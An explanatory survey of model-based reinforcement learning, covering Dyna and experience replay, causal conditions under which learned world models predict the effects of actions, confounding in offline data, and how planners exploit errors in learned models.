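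An accurate model doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in sequence, keeping all its experience. On all three runs, it could no longer do one of the earlier tasks. Its world model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as before, and it still gave the right states high values. Nijjer then froze the model and tried to restore the skill without new real experience. Twenty thousand updates of DreamerV3's usual training in imagination did not reliably restore it on any run. Training the policy to copy the best quarter of its own imagined rollouts restored it on all three.

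The weakness of background planning is that the model's predictions affect the agent's behaviour only through a separate learning process, which can fail. An agent that searches its model at decision time has no stored policy to forget. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, built around a simple model that does not forget. It kept its old skills better than agents with deep world models did.

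These results don't show how much agents can revise their beliefs in general. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that LoCA tests only a local change in reward, in an environment that resets after each episode. An agent could pass LoCA and still fail to revise many other beliefs.

### Is imagination more than memory?

Many model-free agents also store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. In a deterministic world, Dyna-Q's model is little more than such a store, since "imagining" a step from a familiar state means looking up the last real one. Murphy notes that one-step Dyna is then equivalent to experience replay. In the house, an agent that replayed its memory of walking from the hall to the left room would lower the value of turning left to 0, just as Dyna did.

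Dyna-Q differs slightly from experience replay because its table overwrites old results, while a replay buffer keeps them. Replaying an old search of the left room would set the room's value back to 10. The neural planners that failed LoCA had the same problem because they trained their models from a buffer.

So if Dyna is reasoning in this example, an agent replaying suitable memories is too. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, count replay as planning because they use the term for any extra computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data. They also conclude that if a model only generates single steps from states the agent has already visited, it can at best match the real data, so an imperfect learned model should not be expected to beat replay.

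Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, an agent that trained its policy entirely inside a learned model of each game. SimPLe had used about 100,000 real interactions per game and 15.2 million imagined ones. Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent with replay, had looked much worse in earlier comparisons. After they adjusted it to learn more from each interaction, it matched SimPLe's median score within 70,000 interactions. By 100,000 it was about 25% ahead, with only 3.2 million replayed transitions, and it did better on 17 of the 26 games. The result is good evidence against using a model the way SimPLe did on those games, though the two systems differ in more than replay.

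Replacing replay with a model can also make learning unstable, as a two-state example from the same paper shows. An agent estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the second as 2w, where w is a single learned number. There are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. Suppose planning always starts from the first state and the model predicts that the second comes next. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w starts above 0, each update raises it, which raises the next target, so w grows without limit. The agent never updates the second state directly, so nothing brings its value down. Even an accurate model can cause this problem if the states where planning starts don't match the states the model leads to. Uniform replay of whole episodes avoids it when an agent estimates values in this way, because the agent also updates every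 state that appears as an outcome.

Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, removed model error by giving a Dyna agent a perfect model of each of six Atari games. For every real step, the agent imagined 100 single steps from recently visited states. They compared it with an agent that made the same number of updates using only replayed experience. In five of the six games, the perfect model gave little advantage.

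They then kept the budget at 100 imagined steps and varied what they called the planning shape: 100 rollouts of one step, 10 rollouts of 10 steps, or one rollout of 100 steps. One-step rollouts gave the worst results in every game. With longer rollouts, the agent performed almost as well as a model-free agent that had 100 times as much real experience. A longer rollout follows the agent's current policy, which may differ from the policy that produced the experience in its buffer, so it reaches situations that are not in the buffer.

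Learned models complicate this because errors build up along a rollout. Holland and colleagues found that medium lengths were usually best, with performance in the game Asterix peaking at 10 rollouts of 10 steps. In Space Invaders, the learned model predicted the bullets poorly, and planning with it performed badly. When the agent had to learn its model while playing, planning with the model consistently beat extra replay in three of the six games. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that adding imagined experience significantly worsened performance on most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. The same methods work well on similar tasks in another suite that uses the same physics engine.

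A model can therefore add to memory by making predictions about situations the agent has not recorded. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest two ways to get that benefit at less risk. One is to use the model to choose actions instead of training values on its output. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut, the agent tries it and gets evidence that corrects the error, whereas Dyna may first update its Q-values as if the shortcut existed. The other is to plan backwards, using the model to predict which state and action might have led to a known state. A mistake then tends to alter the value of a state that doesn't exist, which does less damage. In a small grid world, backward planning learned faster than forward planning, although forward planning eventually caught up when the world was deterministic.

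### Do people plan like Dyna?

Revaluation came to AI from the study of animals and people, and psychologists have in turn used Dyna as a theory of how people plan. In 2014, Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto ran revaluation experiments designed much like the emptied-room example. People learned which first choices led to which later states, learned new values for the later states alone, and then faced the first choice again. The researchers concluded that a model-based system in the brain trains a habit system by replaying and simulating experience, as Dyna's model trains its Q-values.

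*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes behavioural evidence of this kind. Changes in the value of later states shifted people's earlier preferences, and a distracting mental task abolished the effect, as expected if the updating takes effort. But preferences shifted even when a good planner would have ignored the later states. People may have come to like or dislike a first option because of what they associated with it, which would not require planning.

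Brain imaging gives more direct evidence of replay. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) had people do a two-step revaluation task in a scanner. Some brain activity suggested that people were replaying earlier states while off task, and this activity predicted how well they later revised their choices. This fits Dyna well, since the updating happens between decisions, but the evidence is correlational, so replay could accompany successful replanning without causing it.

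Dyna may also be too slow to explain how quickly people can adjust their plans. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* used a task that mixed one-move and two-move problems, so people had to adjust from one trial to the next, whereas people in the revaluation experiments had several minutes between phases. Dyna could match the faster adjustments only by keeping several sets of learned responses and switching between them at will, which may be beyond any version of Dyna in the brain. People might well use background planning for changes they have time to absorb and decision-time planning for the rest.

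### Agency and reasons

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but systems trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples of correct outputs, are not. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which the philosopher Fred Dretske considered enough for agency. Butlin distinguishes them because reinforcement learning is also sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output helps to bring about.

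This standard is low enough that the model-free learner in the house counts as an agent, even though it would go back to the emptied room. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard, on which the essential property of agency is the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A model-free learner has no such model. Dyna has one in the sense that it can predict the result of an action it is not taking, at least if it has tried that action before. It is harder to say whether Dyna can work out what would have happened on a particular past occasion.

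Butlin has also argued that artificial agents which use a model to search forward can act for reasons. A decision-time planner does this. Dyna is harder to classify, because it uses its model before the choice and only compares numbers when the choice comes. That alone shouldn't disqualify it, since someone who works out on Sunday that the bank will be closed on Monday, and then stays at home on Monday without thinking about it again, is still acting for a reason. However, this person can recall the reason, and can reconsider the trip immediately on hearing that the bank is open after all. By contrast, if someone refilled the left room and Dyna-Q discovered this while inside, it would need the same two imagined updates again before it went back in from the front door.

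## When does a learned model predict what an action causes?

A planner can learn the effects of its actions by counting transitions only if P(s′|s,a) equals P(s′|s,do(a)). Schulte and Poupart argue that the two are equal when an agent learns online, from its own interaction with the environment.

Their argument starts from the fact that the next state and the reward come after the action, so they cannot have caused it. If an action and an outcome tend to occur together and the action is not the reason, something earlier must have caused both. An agent that observes every cause of its own action therefore observes any such common cause, which leaves no hidden confounder.

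### The lemma behind the argument

The formal version is a lemma about causal graphs. Let A be the action, Y any outcomes of interest, and X a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of A. Then

P(Y | X=x, do(A=a)) = P(Y | X=x, A=a)

The intervention deletes one factor, P(a | direct causes of A), from the joint probability of all the variables. Fixing X also fixes those direct causes, so this factor is the same number in every case that remains. The conditional probability of Y is the total for the remaining cases where Y happens, divided by the total for all the remaining cases. The factor multiplies both totals and cancels, so deleting it doesn't change the conditional probability.

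The number must not be zero, though, because an agent learns the full model only if it has some chance of trying every action in every state. In the clinic described earlier, the physicians chose treatments by age alone, so a learner that knows the patients' ages faces no confounding. But they never gave treatment A to anyone younger than 0.8, so the learner has no data on what A does for those patients.

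Trying actions at random does not violate the lemma's condition, even if the agent never records the random number that made it explore. That number is an unobserved cause of the action, but it affects the outcome only through the action, so it is not a confounder.

The lemma also lets an agent predict what a different action would lead to, but it does not let an agent that has already seen the outcome infer what a different action would have led to.

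### A shot at goal

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the lemma with a game like soccer or hockey. The player is either healthy or injured, the goalkeeper is either healthy or injured, and the player is either close to the goal or far from it, all with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and close. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is injured. When the player is close, there are four equally likely cases:

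| Player | Goalkeeper | Does the player choose to shoot? | Would a shot score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | Yes | No |
| Healthy | Injured | Yes | Yes |
| Injured | Healthy | No | No |
| Injured | Injured | No | No |

Suppose first that the learner is the player, who knows their own health. When the player is healthy and close, only the top two cases are possible, and a shot scores in one of them:

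P(score | close, healthy, shot) = 1/2

If someone orders this player to shoot, the same two cases are possible, so P(score | close, healthy, do(shot)) is also 1/2.

Now suppose the learner is a coach with match records that leave out the players' health. Every recorded shot comes from the top two cases, because injured players don't shoot, so P(score | close, shot) is again 1/2. But if the coach orders everyone who is close to shoot, all four cases are possible and only one produces a goal:

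P(score | close, do(shot)) = 1/4

In the records, a shot was evidence that the player was healthy. A shot on the coach's orders is not.

This error carries over into planning. Suppose a team always loses the ball after a shot, and when it doesn't shoot, it stays close to the goal half the time and gets another chance. The coach considers telling players to shoot half the time when they are close. The probability p that they eventually shoot satisfies p = 1/2 + p/4, so p = 2/3. From the records, the coach would estimate that this attack scores with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, but the real probability is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. Collecting more match records would not change the estimate.

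Medical records would help. The coach could then work out the effect of a shot separately for healthy and injured players and weight each by how common it is:

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4

Even so, the 0 has to come from knowing how the game works, because the records contain no shots by injured players. Schulte and Poupart also note that offline learners usually lack the hidden variable, so it isn't clear how often they can use such formulas.

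### Which data are safe to learn from

The player and the coach learned from the same shots, but the coach lacked information the player had used to choose them. Schulte and Poupart call a learner observation-equivalent to the agent that produced the data if both base their decisions on the same observations. This is always true when learning online, but may not be when learning offline from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour.

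| Who chose the actions? | What does the learner observe? | Do the frequencies give causal effects? |
|---|---|---|
| The learner itself | Everything it used to choose | Yes |
| Another agent | The complete state | Yes |
| Another agent | Part of the state, but everything the other agent used | Yes |
| Another agent | Less than the other agent used | Not in general |

The first phase of training for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, belongs in the second row, because it used records of games between Go masters and nothing on the board is hidden. For the third row, *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Atari games, where a human player presumably uses only the picture and sound. The coach belongs in the last row, as does a program that learns to drive from drone footage, if the footage shows where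 the cars are but not the tail lights the drivers were reacting to.

Dyna belongs in the first row. In Sutton's mazes, the agent knew which square it was in and chose its own moves, so the transitions in its table were the effects of those moves. When Dyna simulates a random move from a familiar square, the table correctly predicts what that move would do, regardless of how the agent usually behaves there, as long as the maze hasn't changed.

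Replaying old data is safe for the same reason. A replay buffer usually contains transitions from many earlier versions of the policy, which may have preferred very different actions. Those preferences affect how often each action appears in the buffer, but not what followed it in a given state. Replay is no longer safe if the buffer includes demonstrations by a person who could see more than the agent, or if it leaves out something the policy used to choose actions.

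### Hidden states and limited memory

The mazes were simple because the current square contained all the information needed to predict the result of an action. When part of the state is hidden, an agent's past actions can reveal something about it. A model that ignores the past can therefore be wrong even about data the agent collected itself.

In an example from Gasse and colleagues, a door has two buttons, A and B, and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and B opens it when the light is green. The agent is colour-blind, so A is the better choice, with a 60% chance of opening the door versus 40% for B.

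Now suppose that the light keeps its colour until the door opens, and that the agent always tries A first and switches to B if A fails. In its records, A opens the door 60% of the time and B opens it every time. If its model takes in only what the agent can currently see, a closed door, it will predict that B always works. A planner that uses this model will press B first, which works only 40% of the time. The model leaves out the common cause, the colour of the light. A failed press reveals that the light is green, and the agent chooses B because it remembers that press.

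Gasse and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the model takes in the full history of observations and actions, provided that the agent has some chance of trying every action after every history. The door model would then have separate predictions for pressing B first and for pressing B after A has failed. The first prediction would remain unknown until the agent tried pressing B first. Schulte and Poupart's result has a similar requirement. They summarise the agent's history as a belief, a set of probabilities for the hidden parts of the state, and count this belief as one of the causes of the agent's actions, so the model must take the belief into account too.

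Giving the policy as little memory as the model doesn't help. Suppose the agent remembers nothing and, each time it finds the door closed, presses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. When the light is red, it soon presses A and opens the door. When the light is green, it presses A nine times on average before it presses B. Overall, then, only about 14% of its A presses open the door, compared with 86% of its B presses.

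These figures meet the lemma's condition, because only the closed door and chance influenced the agent's choice. They correctly describe what a press would do at a typical moment under the agent's old behaviour. But at such a moment the light is usually green, because the agent has been pressing A without success. If the agent switches to pressing only B, it will open 40% of the doors and never open the rest. A model of a partly hidden state can therefore be right about one action inserted into the old behaviour and still be wrong about a new policy. This is why the Markov assumption, that the state contains everything relevant about the past, matters so much for planning.

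People may also be unaware of what influences their own choices. Bareinboim gives the example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk they are. If the gambler doesn't account for this, being drunk is a confounder in their own experience. Schulte and Poupart reply that this is unlikely for a computer program, because its interface defines its inputs, and its inputs cause its outputs. That is a good reply for the policy, but the lemma's condition is about the world model's inputs, and programmers often give the model less information than they give the policy.

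### When the model leaves out what the policy used

Predicting every future image takes a lot of computation, so many neural planners don't do it. MuZero's model, for example, predicts rewards and values from the current situation and a sequence of planned actions, without predicting what the agent will observe along the way. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, call this a partial model and show how it can mislead a planner.

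In their example, FuzzyBear, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met and can then hug the bear or run away. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly bear earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The best policy is to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, which earns 0.5 on average.

The model predicts the reward from the starting point and the two actions, leaving out which bear the agent met. Suppose the agent has learned to behave sensibly but does the opposite one time in ten, in order to explore. Nine out of ten of its hugs then went to teddy bears, so the model's estimate for "visit the forest, then hug" is

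0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

If the agent always hugged whatever it met, it would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. The bear is a confounder for the model because it influenced both the agent's choice and the reward. Rezende and colleagues point out that a model could make the same mistake by learning that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

In a second version of the example, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Staying home is better than any policy in the forest, but a planner that uses the partial model will choose the forest because the model predicts 0.85 there.

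The error gets larger as the agent gets better, so training this model on more of the agent's own good behaviour makes it worse. If the agent chooses at random, it hugs both bears equally often and its model gives the correct 0.25, but if it always behaves perfectly, it hugs only teddy bears and its model gives 1, which is twice what the best policy can earn.

This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart, because the agent observed the bear and a model that included the bear would give the right predictions. One remedy is to predict all the observations, but partial models are meant to avoid having to do that. Another is to collect data with a policy that ignores the bear, but in a complex environment such an agent would take far too long to reach interesting situations.

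Rezende and colleagues instead insert a variable, z, between what the agent observes and what it does. The observations can influence the action only through z, and the model learns to predict z and to use it in later predictions. A variable placed like this is an example of what Pearl calls a backdoor, and it gives the effect of an action on an outcome y as

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | z, a)

The formula finds what follows the action for each value of z, then weights the results by how common each value is. It works because, once z is fixed, the choice of action contains no further information about what the agent saw.

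A simple choice for z is the action that the agent intended before any random exploration. In the forest, it intends to hug half the time and run the other half. After an intention to hug, hugging earns 1, because the bear is a teddy. After an intention to run, hugging earns −0.5. The formula then gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 for hugging regardless of intention. The planner can also hug after the first intention and run after the second, for an average of 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so the agent stays at home. The model still doesn't represent bears, but the agent's intention contains enough information about them.

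The method also works with data from a bad policy. If the agent tended to hug grizzlies and run from teddy bears, the planner can do the opposite of what the agent intended. But if the agent's intentions were random, they carry no information about the bear, so the planner can only choose the action that is better on average.

Rezende and colleagues tested this with a version of Dyna. Half of the training experience came from the forest, where the agent had acted correctly 90% of the time. The new policy trained entirely on imagined experience. With the ordinary partial model, it earned less than 0.6 and less than predicted. With the corrected model, it earned 0.6, as predicted. Dyna's learning rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the model's inputs.

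The correction also helped decision-time planners. In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, planners earned visibly less reward with the uncorrected model than with the corrected one, even though all the models trained on data from the same policy. MuZero-style search was less vulnerable than a simpler search. Its value for the first action in a plan is reliable because the model has the information the agent used to choose that action, and this reliable value partly offsets the errors in its values for later actions.

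The corrected model still depends on exploration. If the agent never hugs a bear that it intends to run from, the model cannot learn that hugging one is a bad idea. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the corrected model at first correctly predicted food about half the time. Later in training, when the policy was almost deterministic, the corrected model became too optimistic as well. The planner also needs new data to evaluate any policy that uses information other than the starting state, past actions and z.

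### Learning from someone who knew more

An agent can usually choose what to record about its own decisions, but it often can't when it learns from offline data. Gasse and colleagues describe a robot that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers, who have a wider view than its camera. The drivers brake when they see someone waiting to cross the road, and the person enters the camera's view only after stepping in front of the car. In the recordings, braking is therefore followed by people appearing in front of the car. A robot trained to avoid hitting people might learn never to brake.

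Gasse, Grasset and colleagues call this the delusion problem in their workshop paper *Using Confounded Data in Offline RL*. The robot would correct its mistake with enough experience of its own, but learning about brakes this way is dangerous. Gasse and colleagues therefore look for a way to combine a large confounded record with a small amount of online data.

In the door example, suppose the colour-blind agent watches someone who can see the light. This person presses A 90% of the time when the light is red and 40% of the time when it is green. Overall, they press A 70% of the time, and they press A and the door opens 54% of the time. In the agent's record, A therefore works 0.54/0.70, or 77%, of the time. The same calculation for B gives 0.24/0.30, or 80%, so the agent would choose B, the wrong button.

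The record still limits what the real effects can be. On 54% of all occasions, the person pressed A and it worked, so A must work at least 54% of the time. On another 30%, they pressed B, and A might have worked on all of those occasions or none of them, so A can work at most 84% of the time.

| | Success rate in the record | Range the record allows | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button A | 77% | 54% to 84% | 60% |
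| Button B | 80% | 24% to 94% | 40% |

Suppose the agent now presses each button ten times, and by chance each opens the door five times. On this evidence alone, the buttons are equally good. But 50% is outside the range for A, so the agent should raise its estimate for A to at least 54%, which is enough to make A the better choice.

Gasse and colleagues' method does this without calculating the ranges explicitly. It fits a single model to both sets of data, with a latent variable for whatever the agent cannot observe. The model uses the same rules for how the world works in both sets, but actions may depend on the latent variable in the offline data and only on the agent's own history in the online data. The method then averages over the latent variable to predict the effects of the agent's own actions.

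They prove that this gives the right transition model if the latent variable has at least as many possible values as the true hidden state. They also prove that, with unlimited offline data, the model's predictions stay within the ranges that the record allows. This holds however the observed person behaved, even if they were incompetent and the agent doesn't know what they could see.

Gasse and colleagues tested the method on the door problem and on a standard problem called Tiger, in which an agent must work out from noisy clues which of two doors hides a tiger. Each agent had 512 offline samples and a varying amount of online data. The researchers compared using the online data alone, pooling all the data as if there were no confounding, and using the latent variable. For Tiger, they trained the policy on experience imagined by the model, as Dyna does.

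The latent-variable method needed the least online data in both problems. On the door problem, pooling gave the agent a good start but introduced an error that was hard to overcome as online data came in. The researchers also had the agent watch other people at the door, including one who always chose correctly, one who always chose wrongly and one who chose at random. The latent-variable method matched or beat the alternatives each time. The journal version, *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023), likewise found that naive use of confounded data increased the amount of experience agents needed, while correct use reduced it.

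These were toy problems, for which a latent variable with 32 possible values was enough. In a realistic environment, nobody knows how many values the latent variable needs, and models of this kind are hard to fit. Gasse and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but are encouraged by the success of neural world models with discrete latent variables. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim instead calculate the ranges first and use them to guide an exploring agent. Gasse and colleagues object that this ignores the uncertainty in ranges estimated from limited data.

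An agent with no online data needs stronger assumptions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, study environments where an unobserved context affects both the recorded actions and their results. They find that ordinary model learning is inconsistent there, meaning it may not approach the right answer however much data it has. Their remedy relies on proxies, observed variables that carry information about the hidden context. Hong, Qi and Xu, in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Confounded POMDPs*, also show how to recover the effects of actions from confounded offline data, under technical conditions that include some coverage of the relevant situations in the data. Whether such conditions hold in a particular dataset depends on how the hidden causes work, which the learner cannot observe.

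### When the actions themselves are guesses

Video is a plentiful source of offline data for robots, but most videos of people don't record their actions in a form that a robot could carry out. A latent action model provides a substitute by compressing the change between two neighbouring frames into a short list of numbers, called a latent action. Researchers train a world model to predict future frames from these latent actions, then adapt it to a robot's real controls using a smaller set of labelled recordings.

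A latent action is calculated partly from the next frame, which is the outcome the world model has to predict. This breaks the first step in Schulte and Poupart's argument, that an outcome comes after the action and so can't have caused it. Training rewards the latent action for encoding anything that helps reconstruct that frame, whether or not the person in the video did it, so it can include camera movements or background details.

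In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this problem in DreamDojo, a robot world model trained on human video. When they gave its latent action model two identical frames, it still produced a substantial latent action. Its latent actions also tended to be more similar for different movements in the same recording than for the same kind of movement in different recordings, which suggests that it was encoding the scene.

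They then tested the world model by keeping the first frame fixed and changing only the robot's action. When they set the action to zero, the robot in the predicted video kept moving. When they supplied actions from another recording, the robot in the predicted video did not make the movements from that recording. Both tests are interventions, and the model failed them even though it produced plausible video.

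Their alternative, CD-LAM, changes how the latent action model is trained in three ways. It gives more weight to reconstructing the hand or robot arm and the objects it touches, and less to the background. It pushes the latent action for two identical frames towards zero. It also brings the latent actions for the same broad type of movement, such as pouring or opening, closer together across different scenes. This last change requires rough labels for the type of movement, so it uses some human knowledge about which differences between videos are differences in action.

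Wei and colleagues measured, in pixels, how far the predicted movements were from the correct ones. The table shows the results after both systems were adapted to a robot's controls, for models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Test | DreamDojo, 2B | CD-LAM, 2B | DreamDojo, 14B | CD-LAM, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 12.63 | 8.24 | 11.11 | 7.73 |
| Zero action | 10.71 | 5.03 | 9.36 | 2.18 |
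| Actions from another recording | 24.36 | 22.55 | 24.82 | 21.11 |

CD-LAM reduced the error on recorded actions by about a third and removed most of the larger model's unwanted movement when the action was zero. But when the actions came from another recording, its improvement was only 7% and 15%, and making DreamDojo seven times larger did not help. A planner depends most on predicting the effects of such actions, because it has to compare actions that nobody took in its current situation.

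The quality of the predicted images explained only about 14% of the variation in movement error, so it was a poor guide to whether the model followed the actions it was given. A developer who picked the model with the most realistic videos could easily end up with one that was worse for planning.

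## What happens when a planner trusts a wrong model?

A learned model can be wrong in places even when the learner has the right data and inputs. In Dyna's table, the gaps were easy to find because an action the agent had never tried had only a placeholder. But a neural network predicts an outcome for every state and action, including combinations unlike anything in its training data, and an unsupported prediction can look just like a well-supported one. The harm depends on how the planner uses the model.

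### From predictions to choices

The neural-network method closest to Dyna is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). MBPO stores real transitions in a replay buffer and trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It then picks states from the buffer, simulates a short rollout from each using the learned networks and the current policy, and updates the policy and Q-values on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. The updates come from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard model-free method, so MBPO without the simulated transitions is SAC.

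The Dreamer agents also plan in the background, but they compress each image into an internal state and predict how it will change. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft without practicing in the game. According to Murphy, its world model was trained on 2,500 hours of video of people playing, along with their keyboard and mouse actions. The policy first learned to imitate these players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions.

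An agent that never acts in the real game cannot discover its model's mistakes, so Hafner and colleagues took precautions. They started imagined rollouts from recorded situations and penalized the policy for straying too far from the behavior it first learned by imitation. They also hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts the game, so that the task could affect its predictions only through the actions.

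Other planners search a model at decision time. *DINO-WM* (2024) plans towards a picture of the goal. A pretrained vision network, DINOv2, converts pictures into lists of features, and the world model predicts which features will follow from a sequence of actions. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted final features and those of the goal picture. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of planner. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 10 with the smallest distances, draws 300 more that resemble those, and continues for 30 rounds in total. This procedure, called the cross-entropy method, scores 9,000 sequences to produce one plan.

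### Errors that grow along a rollout

In a rollout, each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Suppose each prediction of an object's position adds a new error of 1 mm. If old errors stay the same size, the total error is at most 50 mm after 50 steps. But if each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, as might happen when a robot is losing its balance, the total can reach 16 mm after 10 steps and more than a metre after 50. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) shows a 450-step rollout in which a simulated figure gradually loses its regular motion.

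Longer rollouts, however, rely less on data from older policies. Janner and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a lower bound on the policy's real return. As rollouts get longer, the error from outdated data shrinks and the error from the model grows. In the worst case, the bound is highest with no imagined data. They justified using some because their models, when tested, predicted the states that later policies reached better than the worst case assumes.

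MBPO therefore keeps rollouts short and starts them from real states, so an agent can practise the late stages of a task without simulating the earlier ones. Janner reports that MBPO's final performance matched that of the best model-free methods, often with a tenth of the data.

Another approach is to make the model tolerate its own mistakes. Dreamer 4's model produces each frame by starting with noise and removing it in a few steps. Hafner and colleagues trained it to predict the clean frame directly, because the usual alternative, predicting the direction from the noise to the frame, left subtle errors that accumulated over long videos. They also added a little noise to the earlier frames given to the model, which made it less sensitive to flaws in frames it had generated.

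### Why planners find the errors

A model can also mislead a planner that looks only one step ahead. Suppose several actions are each worth 10, and the model estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate.

| Actions compared | Average estimate for the chosen action | Its real value |
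|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 10 |

Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but when a planner compares many actions, the highest estimate usually has a large positive error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

So far the planner has only received less than it predicted, because no better action was available. Suppose there is also a familiar action worth 12, which the model predicts exactly. An unfamiliar action looks better than this if the model overestimates its value by more than 2, which happens 16% of the time. With ten unfamiliar actions, the chance that at least one looks better is 82%, and with a hundred it is almost certain. The planner is therefore more likely to reject the familiar action, which is the best choice, when it considers more unfamiliar ones.

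This is the main cause of model exploitation, a planner's tendency to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. Jia and colleagues show that, when errors are independent and normally distributed and the candidates are about equally good, the overestimate is roughly σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the size of the errors and N is the number of candidates. Only errors that differ between candidates matter here, because a model that overrates every action by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

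Background planning is also vulnerable to model errors. Dyna-Q's update takes the highest Q-value among the next actions, which may be an overestimate, and includes it in the value of the previous action. A policy trained on imagined rollouts becomes more likely to choose actions the model overrates, even when it later acts without the model.

### Bad search or bad scoring?

When a plan fails, the planner may have exploited an error in the model, or it may never have considered a good plan. Jia and colleagues found a way to tell which. They took short tasks from recorded demonstrations, so they had a sequence of actions that they knew would work for each task. After a failure, they had the model score that sequence. If it scored better than every plan the planner had considered, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had found it. Otherwise,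 the scoring was at fault.

They first applied this to PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. The planner with DINO-WM solved 62 of 96 test tasks, and 29 of its 34 failures were search failures. In Metaworld, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it solved 45 of 112 tasks, and all 67 failures were scoring failures.

In Metaworld, the problem was the model's predictions, not the use of distance to the goal picture to measure success. Jia and colleagues carried out the plans and calculated each distance twice, once from the real outcome and once from the model's prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real distances scored 0.94 at separating successes from failures, and the predicted distances scored 0.54. The known solutions had a real distance of 0, but the model predicted 0.58 for them and 0.32 for the plans that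 the planner preferred.

More search therefore helps only when tasks fail because the planner searched too little. On PushT, drawing four times as many candidates raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 70. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but solved 43 tasks instead of 45. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, it solved 34 Metaworld tasks instead of 27, a difference that could be due to chance.

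Metaworld differs from PushT in many ways, so Jia and colleagues also ran an experiment on PushT in which they made only the model worse, by storing its numbers less precisely. With the full DINO-WM model, a search that started from similar demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new tasks. With 5-bit numbers it solved 44, and with 3-bit numbers it solved none. For comparison, they averaged the actions in the 30 most similar demonstrations and carried out the result without using the model. This solved 53 tasks, so the agent did better without the model than with the 5-bit or 3-bit version.

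The same was true in Metaworld, even with the model at full precision. Averaging 30 demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. But averaging is not a general substitute for planning. It requires many demonstrations of similar tasks and must be told where the robot's hand should end up, and it did badly on tasks that required a precise path.

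### The cost of looking only a few steps ahead

Imagining only a few steps and planning again after each action may limit the errors that build up along a rollout. But Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that this has a serious drawback for planners that score a plan by its distance from the goal. They used sixteen Metaworld tasks that took an expert between 16 and 53 steps, and tested whether a world model ranked the expert's next five steps above random alternatives at points along expert demonstrations. With five-step rollouts, it did so reliably only when the target was no more than five to ten steps ahead. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend this range.

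The difficulty lies in the score, because the distance to the goal doesn't shrink when a robot's gripper has to move around an object before picking it up. Alrasheed and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With the simulator and five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. The learned model did almost as well at twenty steps, with 40%.

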